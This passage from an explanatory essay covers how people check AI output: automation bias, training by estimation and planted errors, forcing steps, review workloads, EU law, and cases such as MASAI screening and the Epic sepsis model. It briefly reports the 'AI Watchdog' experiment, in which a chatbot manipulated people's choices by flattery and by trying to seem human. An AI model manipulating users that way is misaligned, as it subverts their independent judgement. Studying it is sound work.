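At the university contest, the relationship seemed to be reversed. Among competitors who had started on Codeforces in the AI era, those who shifted more towards the pattern before the contest tended to be on higher-scoring teams, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Yao's explanation is that people who used AI to practise more effectively got through the qualifying rounds, while those who used it in place of practice were eliminated. The two groups had similar records on the open website.

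That is plausible, but the study cannot rule out other explanations. A programmer who is simply getting better will also solve more problems at the first attempt. Those who qualified were probably more talented to begin with, and the contest scores are team scores. The ratings could also be misleading because some people may have used AI in the rated contests.

If Yao is right, exams without AI identify who has the skill but do not necessarily create it, though people may practice more if they know an exam is coming. Individual results matter as well as the average, which can hide people who are falling behind. In an experiment with patent lawyers that Yao describes, junior lawyers who had used AI for three months did no better on average than a comparison group on a task without it, but more of them scored either well or badly.

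### Teaching people to estimate and find mistakes

People can also practise the sniff test directly. The students with the rigged calculator might have noticed more of its mistakes if they had estimated the answers first. A teacher can ask for a rough answer and a reason before anyone opens a calculator or chatbot. To estimate the city's electricity use, for example, a student might multiply one household's use by the number of households. Comparing the estimate with the true figure afterwards teaches the student how far to trust their estimates, which is the factor of k from earlier.

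Learners can practise finding mistakes too. In *Cognitive Objectives in a LOGO Debugging Curriculum* (1988), Klahr and Carver explicitly taught children to find faults in simple programs by describing how the result differed from the plan, working out what kind of fault could cause that difference, and then looking for it. The children got better at fixing programs and at correcting written instructions unrelated to computers. In *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system* (2014), Adams, McLaren and colleagues had pupils find and correct mistakes in worked decimal problems. These pupils did about as well as others immediately afterwards, but better on a later test.

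Neither study involved AI, and the learners knew there was something to find. Practice that more closely resembled checking AI output would mix right and wrong answers without revealing how many were wrong. A firm could give its accountants ten AI-written summaries, three containing mistakes taken from its own records, and reveal the mistakes afterwards. The score should also penalize rejecting correct summaries, or people could do well by objecting to everything. This exercise would give reviewers feedback that ordinary work seldom provides and that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for reliable intuition.

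The exercises would need new mistakes whenever the tool changed. They also can't replace knowledge of the subject. More practice at being suspicious would not have taught the online workers the accounting rule they needed to check the emissions figures. A course on AI also did not fully protect the physicians who took it.

### Comparing the practices

| Practice | Main cost | Does it train people to catch errors? | Evidence |
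|---|---|---|---|
| Flying by hand on normal flights | More workload for the crew | Partly, if the pilots also do the thinking | No comparison of pilots who do more and less of it |
| Surprise exercises in a simulator | Simulator and instructor time | Yes, if pilots have to work out what is wrong | Indirect: predictable practice may not carry over |
| A technical adviser on each shift | A salary, or extra duties for an operator | It adds a person who can | No clear measure of its effect |
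| Working with the AI off | The time the AI would have saved | It maintains the knowledge, but gives no practice at checking AI | Mixed and indirect |
| Tests of unaided performance | Preparing and taking the tests | They mainly show who needs practice | One observational study of programmers |
| Tutors that give hints, or feedback on AI use | Little, once someone has built them | Not directly | Randomized experiments, but only on learning |
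| Estimating and finding planted mistakes | Preparing realistic examples | Yes | Small studies without AI |

The more time an AI tool saves, the more output people lose by working without it. If it lets an accountant do two days' work in one, a day without it each month reduces output by half a day, or about 2.5% of a 20-day month. Fifteen minutes a week of estimating and looking for planted mistakes takes about 0.6% of a 40-hour week. The weekly exercise takes less time and is closer to the job of checking, but the full day gives practice at the whole task, including parts that nobody thought to put in an exercise. A trainee who has never done the work probably needs far more full days without AI, because fifteen minutes a week can keep knowledge fresh but is unlikely to build it.

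None of this research establishes how often people should practise, and the answer probably differs between skills. An employer could start with a test every three months, then test less often if scores hold steady or add practice between tests if they fall. People may need to practise for rare emergencies even when their scores are good, because a pilot who loses the airspeed readings has no time to relearn pitch and power.

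## How should work be arranged so that errors are noticed?

Practice can teach people enough to notice an error, but they may still not use what they know, as happened with many of the students given the rigged calculator. Employers can make reviewers more likely to use their knowledge by changing when they see the AI's answer, what appears beside it and how many answers they have to check. Researchers have tested the timing and presentation of AI answers in experiments, but advice about workload and rotation relies mostly on expert opinion and arithmetic.

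### Answering before the AI does

People who see an AI tool's answer first tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Recording their own answer first, a form of cognitive forcing, gives them an independent answer to compare with the tool's and a reason to look closer if the two disagree.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three forcing steps. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. In some versions of the task, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In others, people had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the AI's suggestion and explanation.

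| People who picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people given a forcing step were right more than three times as often as people using the AI without one, but they still did much worse than people without AI. Making people answer first was not measurably better than making them wait or click a button.

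The forcing steps did not improve accuracy overall, which suggests that they also made people reject more good suggestions. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people were right about 72% of the time without a forcing step and 67% with one. That difference could be chance. If it is real, forcing steps would lower overall accuracy by almost four points when used with an AI that is wrong only 5% of the time. An employer might still accept that loss if following a wrong answer did far more harm than rejecting a right one.

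People who enjoy demanding thinking gained more from the steps. When the AI was wrong, the share of them who chose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11%. Among everyone else, the share rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that was not statistically significant.

Later experiments are less encouraging. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks that an AI had already planned and drafted, and planted errors in three of the plans. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, and another had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

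People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer of the flawed drafts than people who considered what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from the group with no forcing step. The assumptions group judged the drafts most accurately in the raw figures, but least accurately after the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks. Their conclusion that looking for assumptions reduces overreliance therefore seems premature. In separate interviews, both kinds of question led people to return to steps and source documents they had skipped. Getting people to do this is worth copying, even if the questions themselves add little.

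*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot tried to manipulate 150 people's choices, for instance by flattering them. Without a warning, people followed its recommendations 72% of the time. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 54%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, they followed 63% of the recommendations, which was not significantly different from either of the other rates. The paper also cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce the effect of biased AI advice on decisions about mental health emergencies.

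Extra effort can do harm in the wrong place. In the emissions experiment, workers corrected fewer of the AI's errors when they had to type in the correct figure themselves. A forcing step should come before the reviewer accepts the answer, and disagreeing should take no more work than agreeing.

Answering before seeing the tool's output makes most sense where a mistake would be serious and the reviewer can form a rough answer without redoing the job. An accountant can write down a rough estimate of this quarter's profit in two minutes. But a reviewer would have to read most of a sixty-page report to form their own view of what matters in it, so the tool would save them little time.

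### Explanations that make checking cheap

An explanation helps if checking it is much easier than doing the task. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) illustrates this with a maze. Solving the maze can take a long time, but if an AI tool draws its proposed path, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Other explanations only show how a tool reached its answer. If a tool classifies a text as positive or negative and highlights the words that influenced it most, readers still have to judge the text for themselves, and the highlighting may lead them to trust a wrong answer.

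Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea in five maze experiments with 731 people. A simulated AI chose one of four exits and was usually wrong in 20% of the mazes. In the first experiment, showing people the AI's path made them less likely to accept its wrong answers in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. Showing the path made no difference in the two smaller sizes, which people could more easily solve alone.

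In later experiments, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check. A path highlighted on a maze takes less work to check than written directions such as "left, up, right", which people have to trace themselves. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned more money. Both results fit the earlier calculation of what a check is worth, since a clear path makes checking easier and a bonus makes it more valuable to the person doing it.

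Language models usually explain themselves in prose, which is harder to check than a line through a maze. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult questions with two possible answers. A chatbot's answer came with an explanation, with links to sources, with both or with neither:

| Shown with the chatbot's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
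|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

(People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether or not it was right. Sources made them more likely to accept its right answers and less likely to accept its wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 people never opened a source. When the chatbot was wrong, people gave the right answer 37% of the time if they opened a source and 24% of the time if they had sources but opened none. Those who opened sources also spent about twice as long on the question, and they may have been more careful to begin with. The sources in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, but an AI tool's sources sometimes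 aren't.

An explanation that contradicts itself can help people notice a wrong answer. When asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, the chatbot said yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't. But only three of the explanations contradicted themselves, and such contradictions will become rarer if models become more consistent.

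Employers should therefore prefer tools that show evidence in a form people can check quickly. A tool that drafts reports could put each figure beside the passage it came from, so that a reviewer compares two numbers instead of searching a long document. This makes a miscopied figure easy to catch, but it won't reveal an important passage that the tool left out.

### Planting errors on purpose

Airport baggage screeners face an extreme form of the low-prevalence effect, because almost no bag contains a weapon. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they notice something suspicious. If the threat is fictional, they see a message saying so and can then examine the real image. They also see a message if they miss a fictional threat.

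Adding fictional weapons changes the screeners' job as well as measuring how well they do it. Suppose a screener checks 200,000 bags a year, one bag in a million contains a real weapon, and the software adds a fictional one to every hundredth bag. The screener would see a real weapon about once in five years, but would see about 2,000 fictional ones each year and get feedback on every one. This resembles the burst of frequent targets that helped the searchers in Wolfe and colleagues' experiments.

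Managers need many projections to judge one person. If a screener catches 40 out of 50, or 80%, their true rate could plausibly be between 67% and 89%, allowing for chance. Screeners may also learn to recognize the pictures in the software's library and still miss a weapon that looks different. Because real weapons are so rare, an airport can't easily confirm that people with better scores catch more of them.

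Banks are now hearing similar advice about AI agents. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* cites a survey of 230 American bank professionals in which 34% chose automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety arrangements, the most common answer. Leigh Coney, a consultant, recommends that companies periodically put errors into AI outputs, record whether reviewers notice them and share the results anonymously with the team. He also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are, since high confidence with low accuracy is a warning sign. The article gives no example of a bank that has done this or measured the effect.

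Seeded errors can also help a team estimate how many real errors it misses:

real errors present ≈ real errors found ÷ share of seeded errors caught.

If reviewers catch 8 of 10 seeded errors and find 12 real ones, there were probably about 15 real errors, of which they missed three. This assumes that the seeded errors are as hard to find as the real ones. People who invent errors may make them too obvious, which would make the reviewers look better than they are. It would be better to seed real mistakes that reviewers once missed, which could be found by auditing past outputs, as Coney suggests.

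Preparing seeded errors takes time, and a seeded error that reaches a client does as much harm as a real one. It is safer to plant them in copies of old reports that nobody will send. Reviewers should know that a colleague plants the errors. Otherwise they may lose trust in the tool, as Bainbridge feared. The team also has to count how many correct passages reviewers reject.

### How much each person reviews

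If a proper check, including opening the sources, takes 20 minutes, one person can do at most 24 in an eight-hour day without a break. A manager who assigns 60 leaves only eight minutes for each, which is too short for a proper check. More time may not stop reviewers deferring to the tool, since time pressure made no clear difference to deference in the puzzle and pathology experiments, but it would let them open the sources.

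Checking can also take too long. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gave American Banker the example of an AI agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. That may cost more than doing the work by hand. Hall warned that commercial pressure makes it tempting to report only the three minutes.

It is less clear how long one sitting should last. The half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited is for watching a display where little happens, so it may not apply to reading a contract, which is more varied work. A team could look for its own limit by comparing how many seeded errors people catch early and late in a session.

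Coney also recommends moving reviews between teams, choosing a different "AI skeptic" each week to look for errors that reviewers missed, and occasionally bringing in outside experts. A reviewer who is new to a tool has not become complacent after months of correct outputs, but one who is also new to the client knows less about what its figures should look like. It therefore makes sense to rotate reviews among people who know the subject, though nobody quoted in the article gives measurements of how much rotation helps.

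### Sending risky work to closer review

A team can save time by checking some outputs more closely than others. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends that automated systems pass unclear cases to a person. A system that assesses welfare claims, for example, should alert someone when a claimant's records conflict with the income they declared.

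The same paper warns against assuming that a system will detect when it faces a situation it can't handle. In 2016, a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. When deciding which outputs need a close check, the team should therefore consider how much harm an error could do and where the tool has failed before, along with the tool's own confidence. It should also closely check a random sample of the rest, because otherwise it would have little chance of discovering that it had misjudged which work was safe.

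### An illustration with 100 reports a week

In a hypothetical example of how these arrangements could fit together, three people review 100 AI-drafted client reports a week. They classify 20 as risky, because the client will act on the figures or the report is a new kind, and the other 80 as routine.

For each risky report, the reviewer takes 5 minutes to write down the expected main figure and conclusion from the client's data before opening the draft. They then spend 20 minutes reading the draft and opening the sources behind its main claims. Each routine report gets a 5-minute sniff test, and 8 of the 80, chosen at random, also get the 20-minute check. The team limits each session to 40 minutes, and reviewers swap clients every month.

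Suppose that two of the risky reports and two of the routine ones contain a serious error, that a full check catches 80% of errors and that a sniff test catches 40%. On average, the team would do better than if it gave every report a sniff test, and take less than half as long as if it checked every report fully:

| Arrangement | Reviewing time per week | Serious errors caught, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
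| Sniff test for every report | 8.3 hours | 1.6 |
| Full check for risky reports and a sample of the rest | 17.7 hours | 2.5 |
| Full check for every report | 41.7 hours | 3.2 |

The mixed arrangement takes about 11 more hours than sniff tests alone for each extra error it catches. Checking everything fully takes about 33 more hours than the mixed arrangement for each further error caught. The mixed arrangement is the best of the three if a serious error does harm equivalent to between 11 and 33 hours of work. If an error could injure someone, the team should check everything fully.

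The team doesn't know its real catch rates, so each week the manager spends an hour planting errors in copies of five old reports, four routine and one risky, and the team spends another 45 minutes reviewing them. Suppose that after ten weeks, sniff tests have caught 16 of the 40 errors planted in routine reports. That is 40%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 55%. If sniff tests have also found 7 real errors, the formula suggests that there were 17 or 18 in total, and that about ten reached clients.

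The manager could then look at what kinds of error the reviewers missed. If most were figures that didn't match their sources, a tool that shows the source beside each figure might help more than spending longer on each review. Ten weeks is too short to rank the three reviewers, since each would have seen only about 17 seeded errors.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the companies that provide high-risk AI systems and the organizations that use them. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organizations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

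The Act originally scheduled these duties to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, possibly until December 2027 and August 2028. Organizations can check the current text of the Act for the dates that apply to them.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 of the Act is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They criticize how it divides responsibility. The provider has to make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias, but the bias occurs in the organization that uses the system, where managers set workload, training and incentives. The duty is also hard to enforce. To prove that an overseer was biased, a court would need to know what an unbiased person would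 have decided, and for many decisions nobody can establish that.

People can know about a bias and still not resist it. According to UXmatters' *The Anchoring Effect in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026), people anchor on a number even when they know it is arbitrary and have been told to ignore it. In the manipulation experiment, people noticed the chatbot's attempts to seem human more often than its other tactics, but they still followed its recommendations 73% of the time when it tried to seem human.

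The warning that worked in that experiment appeared while people were deciding, and it changed their choices without increasing their reported awareness. A well-timed warning might therefore help people even if they never become more aware, whereas a provider could meet a duty to inform them without affecting their decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's forthcoming technical standards should refer to the current state of research on automation bias, and that both providers and users should be accountable for following it. Such standards could require an organization to report its reviewers' results on seeded errors, which would be better evidence of oversight than a training certificate.

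Overseers also need the authority to change or overrule a system. In 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardize grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS paper points out that the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm. It adds that people who can overrule a system may still hesitate because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right.

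### Who is responsible for a missed error?

How much blame a reviewer deserves depends partly on whether their automation bias was weak (they never looked at the contrary evidence) or strong (they saw it and followed the tool anyway). Weak bias looks like negligence, but Jovchevski and colleagues regard strong bias as a failure to exercise one's own judgement, which overseers have a duty to do when the stakes are high. Telling reviewers to look harder would not correct strong bias.

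An error counts as either kind of automation bias only if the person had contrary evidence within reach. If a pilot follows a wrong navigation instruction and no instrument contradicts it, the error is not due to automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors that people make under an unreasonable workload. They discuss reports that Israeli military analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds approving each target proposed by an AI system called Lavender. They argue that if the analysts had no time to verify the targets, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. This argument moves responsibility from the analysts towards whoever set the pace.

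A tool's design can also lead people to make errors they would otherwise have avoided. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Other cockpit indicators contradicted this advice, but 75% of the pilots followed it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. Each pilot could have read the indicators, but blaming individual pilots will prevent few errors if changing the checklist triples the error rate.

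In the illustration, reviewers have 5 minutes for a routine report and 20 minutes for a risky one, so that they can open its sources. A reviewer who misses an error in a routine report that only the 20-minute check would reveal has done the job as the team designed it. The team accepted that risk when it chose the mixed arrangement. A reviewer who skips the sources on a risky report is more plausibly negligent. If the reviewer saw the discrepancy in the source and approved the report anyway, the manager should find out why before deciding who is at fault. The reviewer may have trusted the tool too much or learned that objecting to it leads to trouble.

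## Is a human check worth having when the tool is better than the person?

Blaming a reviewer for missing an error is fair only if the review was worth doing. Many people now check the work of AI tools that do the job better than they would. In 1983, Bainbridge asked how operators could judge a computer's decisions when the computer had been given those decisions because the operators' own judgement was not good enough. Reviewers in that position will catch some errors, but they may also overrule correct answers.

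### The case for removing the reviewer

Critics of human checking can point to a trial in which doctors did much worse than the AI they were using. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources, and the rest could not. Graders who did not know which physicians had used GPT-4 scored their possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and their proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

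On those figures, leaving the doctors out would have given the best answers to these six cases. But the doctors were not reviewing the answers that scored 92%. They had to decide what to ask GPT-4, and 9 of the 25 who were given it had used it at most once before, while the researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds. Other clinicians had also examined the patients and chosen which facts to include in the written cases, which is a large part of diagnosis. Goh and colleagues therefore warn against reading the result as a case for AI diagnosis without physicians. However, the trial took place in late 2023, and AI models have improved a great deal since.

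Doctors may benefit more from a tool that offers suggestions without being asked. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some of them, an AI assistant listened and displayed suggestions. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and these included the right one in about 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it. The doctors could not look anything up in either case, so the study compared the assistant with no help at all. One of the researchers is also affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 56% of the time if they could see it and 39% if they could not, though that difference may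 be due to chance.

A much larger body of evidence suggests that people often make a better tool's results worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported differences as Hedges' g, where a value of 1 means that two averages are one standard deviation apart. People with AI did better than people alone (0.64), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.23). The combination did worse than the AI when the AI was better alone (−0.54), but it did better than people alone when they were better than the AI (0.46).

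Those experiments dated from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (−0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples, so some individual figures may be wrong.

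Matching the better of the two is a demanding standard, because an employer has to know in advance whether the person or the AI will do better. But if the AI is clearly better, these averages are a good reason to doubt that adding a person improves the result.

### Why better reviewers gain more

Three experiments in the 2024 analysis used the same design for different tasks. Two of them had opposite results:

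| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate at both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. The people judging hotel reviews did little better than guessing, so they had little basis for choosing between their own answer and the AI's. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but a sniff test depends on the same kind of knowledge of the task.

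A trivia tournament gives some support for keeping a human check. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) put 23 experienced players into teams with AI agents. For one kind of question, each team agreed on its own answer, saw two agents' answers, and then gave a final one. The teams did better with AI than either people or AI did alone. They missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of cases. In 5.5% of cases, they reached the right answer when neither they nor the agents had it at first. But the agents were right only 30% to 80% of the time, and the question writers had targeted weaknesses of both people and AI. The players were therefore working with agents that had different strengths from theirs but were not far better than they were.

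### How a careful reviewer can add errors

A reviewer can make results worse even while catching most of a tool's errors. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer has the final say. The reviewer corrects 60% of the errors, which leaves 8, but also replaces 5% of the 980 correct outputs with wrong answers, which adds 49. The number of wrong outputs rises from 20 to 57.

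This happens because there are 49 right outputs for every wrong one, so even a small rate of mistaken objections outweighs a high catch rate. Review reduces the number of errors only if

catch rate × wrong outputs > false-override rate × right outputs,

which is the same as

catch rate ÷ false-override rate > right outputs ÷ wrong outputs.

Here the left side is 60 ÷ 5 = 12 and the right side is 980 ÷ 20 = 49. Even catching every error would not be enough, since 100 ÷ 5 is only 20. To break even with a 60% catch rate, the reviewer could overrule no more than about 1.2% of the correct outputs.

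The same reviewer would have been useful with a worse tool, because a catch rate 12 times the false-override rate is high enough when more than one output in 13 is wrong. A reviewer who used to help can therefore start to do harm after the tool is upgraded, even if they are just as careful as before. The low-prevalence effect would lower both rates, so it could help or hurt.

Managers can apply this test without knowing the tool's error rate, because it is met when more than half of the reviewer's overrides are corrections. In the example, only 12 of 61 are corrections. A manager could have somebody independently redo a sample of the overridden outputs and count how often the reviewer was right. The number of overrides is much less informative. Sánchez points out that when doctors almost never overrule a tool, they may be accepting its output uncritically, or the tool may be accurate.

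### Asking for a second look

The result changes if the reviewer's doubt leads to a second check instead of an override. Suppose a colleague redoes the 61 outputs that the reviewer questioned, working from the original documents:

| Arrangement | Tool's errors left | Errors added | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| The reviewer has the final say | 8 | 49 | 57 |
| A colleague redoes the questioned outputs and is right 90% of the time | 9.2 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
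| A colleague redoes the questioned outputs and is always right | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Of the 61 questioned outputs, 49 were correct, so leaving them all unchanged would be right 80% of the time. The colleague only has to be right more often than that to reduce the number of errors. The colleague checks only those 61 outputs, but the reviewer still has to read all 1,000. Whether that time is well spent depends on the value of a check, as calculated earlier.

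A sniff test suits this arrangement because readers can use it to notice that something looks wrong, but rarely to find the right answer. An accountant who finds a profit figure surprisingly high has good reason to check the ledger, but not to enter a lower number.

Counting errors also treats them all as equally harmful. Suppose the tool's 20 errors are missed cancers, and the reviewer's false overrides call healthy people back for another scan. Giving the reviewer the final say would prevent 12 missed cancers but cause 49 unnecessary scans, and many patients would accept that trade. In general, the reviewer reduces total harm if one of the tool's errors does more than about four times (49 ÷ 12) as much harm as a wrong override. Sometimes the override does more harm, as when the operators at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency pumps.

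### Finding the answers that people get right

People can improve on a better tool's answers only if they are right about some of the things it gets wrong, and if somebody can tell which things those are. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested both conditions with more than 420 online participants and GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model. The questions covered science, facts, long documents and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the main test questions correctly, while the participants' majority answer was correct on 49.9%.

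On 8.9% of the questions, the participants were right and the AI was wrong. Always choosing the better answer would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The researchers' best method, which chose between the answers by how confident the AI and the participants were, reached 69.3%. That was 0.4 points higher than the AI alone, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The method failed mainly because the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

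The researchers also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where its confidence was low. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about level with the AI alone at 37.7%. They gained 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and 5.3 points on those it had answered incorrectly, though the second gain could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to overreliance, and they describe participants who used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut on tedious questions. On average, though, people's accuracy did not fall on the questions the AI got wrong.

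The participants were not experts, and specialists might have corrected more of the AI's mistakes on the science questions. Even these participants did slightly better than the AI on one of the three deception tests (83.3% to 81.7%). They noticed attempts to manipulate people, while the AI was better at noticing technical threats. An employer might get more from a reviewer who looks for the kinds of error the tool tends to miss than from one who redoes all its work.

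The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues tentatively supports dividing work between people and AI. Combinations did better when each handled different parts of a task. But the researchers had not randomly assigned tasks to be divided or shared, so the divided tasks may have differed from the shared ones in other ways.

### Breast screening with less human reading

Sweden's MASAI trial tested one way of dividing the work between radiologists and AI. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. Under the trial's method, an AI tool marked suspicious areas and scored each woman's images for cancer risk, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two read them. The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this method or to two radiologists without AI (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported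 mammography screening*).

Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for those without it, and did 44% less reading. Some cancers would never have made the woman ill, so finding more isn't always a benefit. Gommers and colleagues also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the totals as 82 with AI and 93 without. The difference could be chance, but a large increase in interval cancers with AI is unlikely. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

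MASAI is good evidence that radiologists can read much less and still find more cancers when they use AI, but it doesn't show whether they add anything to the AI, because no group had AI alone. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did test AI alone. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and one radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many. Both estimates are uncertain by about 0.05 either way, so the radiologist's contribution to detection was small at most. These figures don't include how many healthy women were called back under each method.

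The experiments in which wrong AI advice misled radiologists included far more AI errors than a screening programme would see, which may be why MASAI went better. Sánchez suggests another reason, that a radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, while checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation. The programme also has a second check, because a radiologist's suspicion leads to more tests before any treatment.

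### The sepsis model that passed the wrong test

A tool can also fail in a way that checking individual cases will not reveal. A well-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) evaluated at the University of Michigan's hospitals in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model missed two thirds of sepsis cases there. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, but only 183 of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, or about one potentially useful warning for every 38 patients flagged.

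Epic had reported that its model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 76% to 83% of the time. The Michigan researchers found 63%, where a useless model would get 50%. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to what the developers had trained the model to predict. They had identified cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a doctor intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognize sepsis, but hospitals wanted help with the cases that doctors miss.

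Sánchez describes a similar mistake in an algorithm that selected patients for extra care. It used the predicted cost of each patient's treatment as a substitute for how ill they were. American hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm ranked Black patients too low. When researchers simulated replacing cost with a direct measure of illness, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

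A more accurate model would not have fixed either problem, because both models had the wrong goal. Researchers had to ask what each tool was for and compare its record with that purpose across thousands of patients. Both cases therefore support having people set a tool's goals and audit its results more than having a person approve every output.

Such audits have to continue after an upgrade. Epic released a new version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was clearly better at four health systems, scoring 82% to 92% on the same measure. With the model set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The alert threshold needed for this ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results.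 More than 100 organizations were still using the original version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan evaluation.

### What machines can check

If people are poor at checking every output, machines can do some of the checking. Programmers use automatic tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. If a test expects a €100 refund for a returned €100 purchase, it will catch a program that pays back €10, as reliably on the thousandth run as on the first. But someone has to think of testing the case where a customer paid partly with a voucher, and decide what the refund should be.

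A second AI model can review work that nobody can write a test for, such as a contract. If it caught 60% of errors, wrongly rejected 5% of correct outputs and had the final say, it would also raise the number of errors from 20 to 57, as in the override calculation. Its objections should therefore also lead to a closer check.

The second model may also make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose 10 of the tool's 20 errors come from a misconception that the second model shares. If the second model catches none of those and 90% of the rest, 11 errors remain. A third model with the same misconception would catch about one more, while a person who catches only 30% of errors of every kind would catch about three. A person who is a weaker reviewer overall can therefore add more than another model, if the person doesn't share its misconception.

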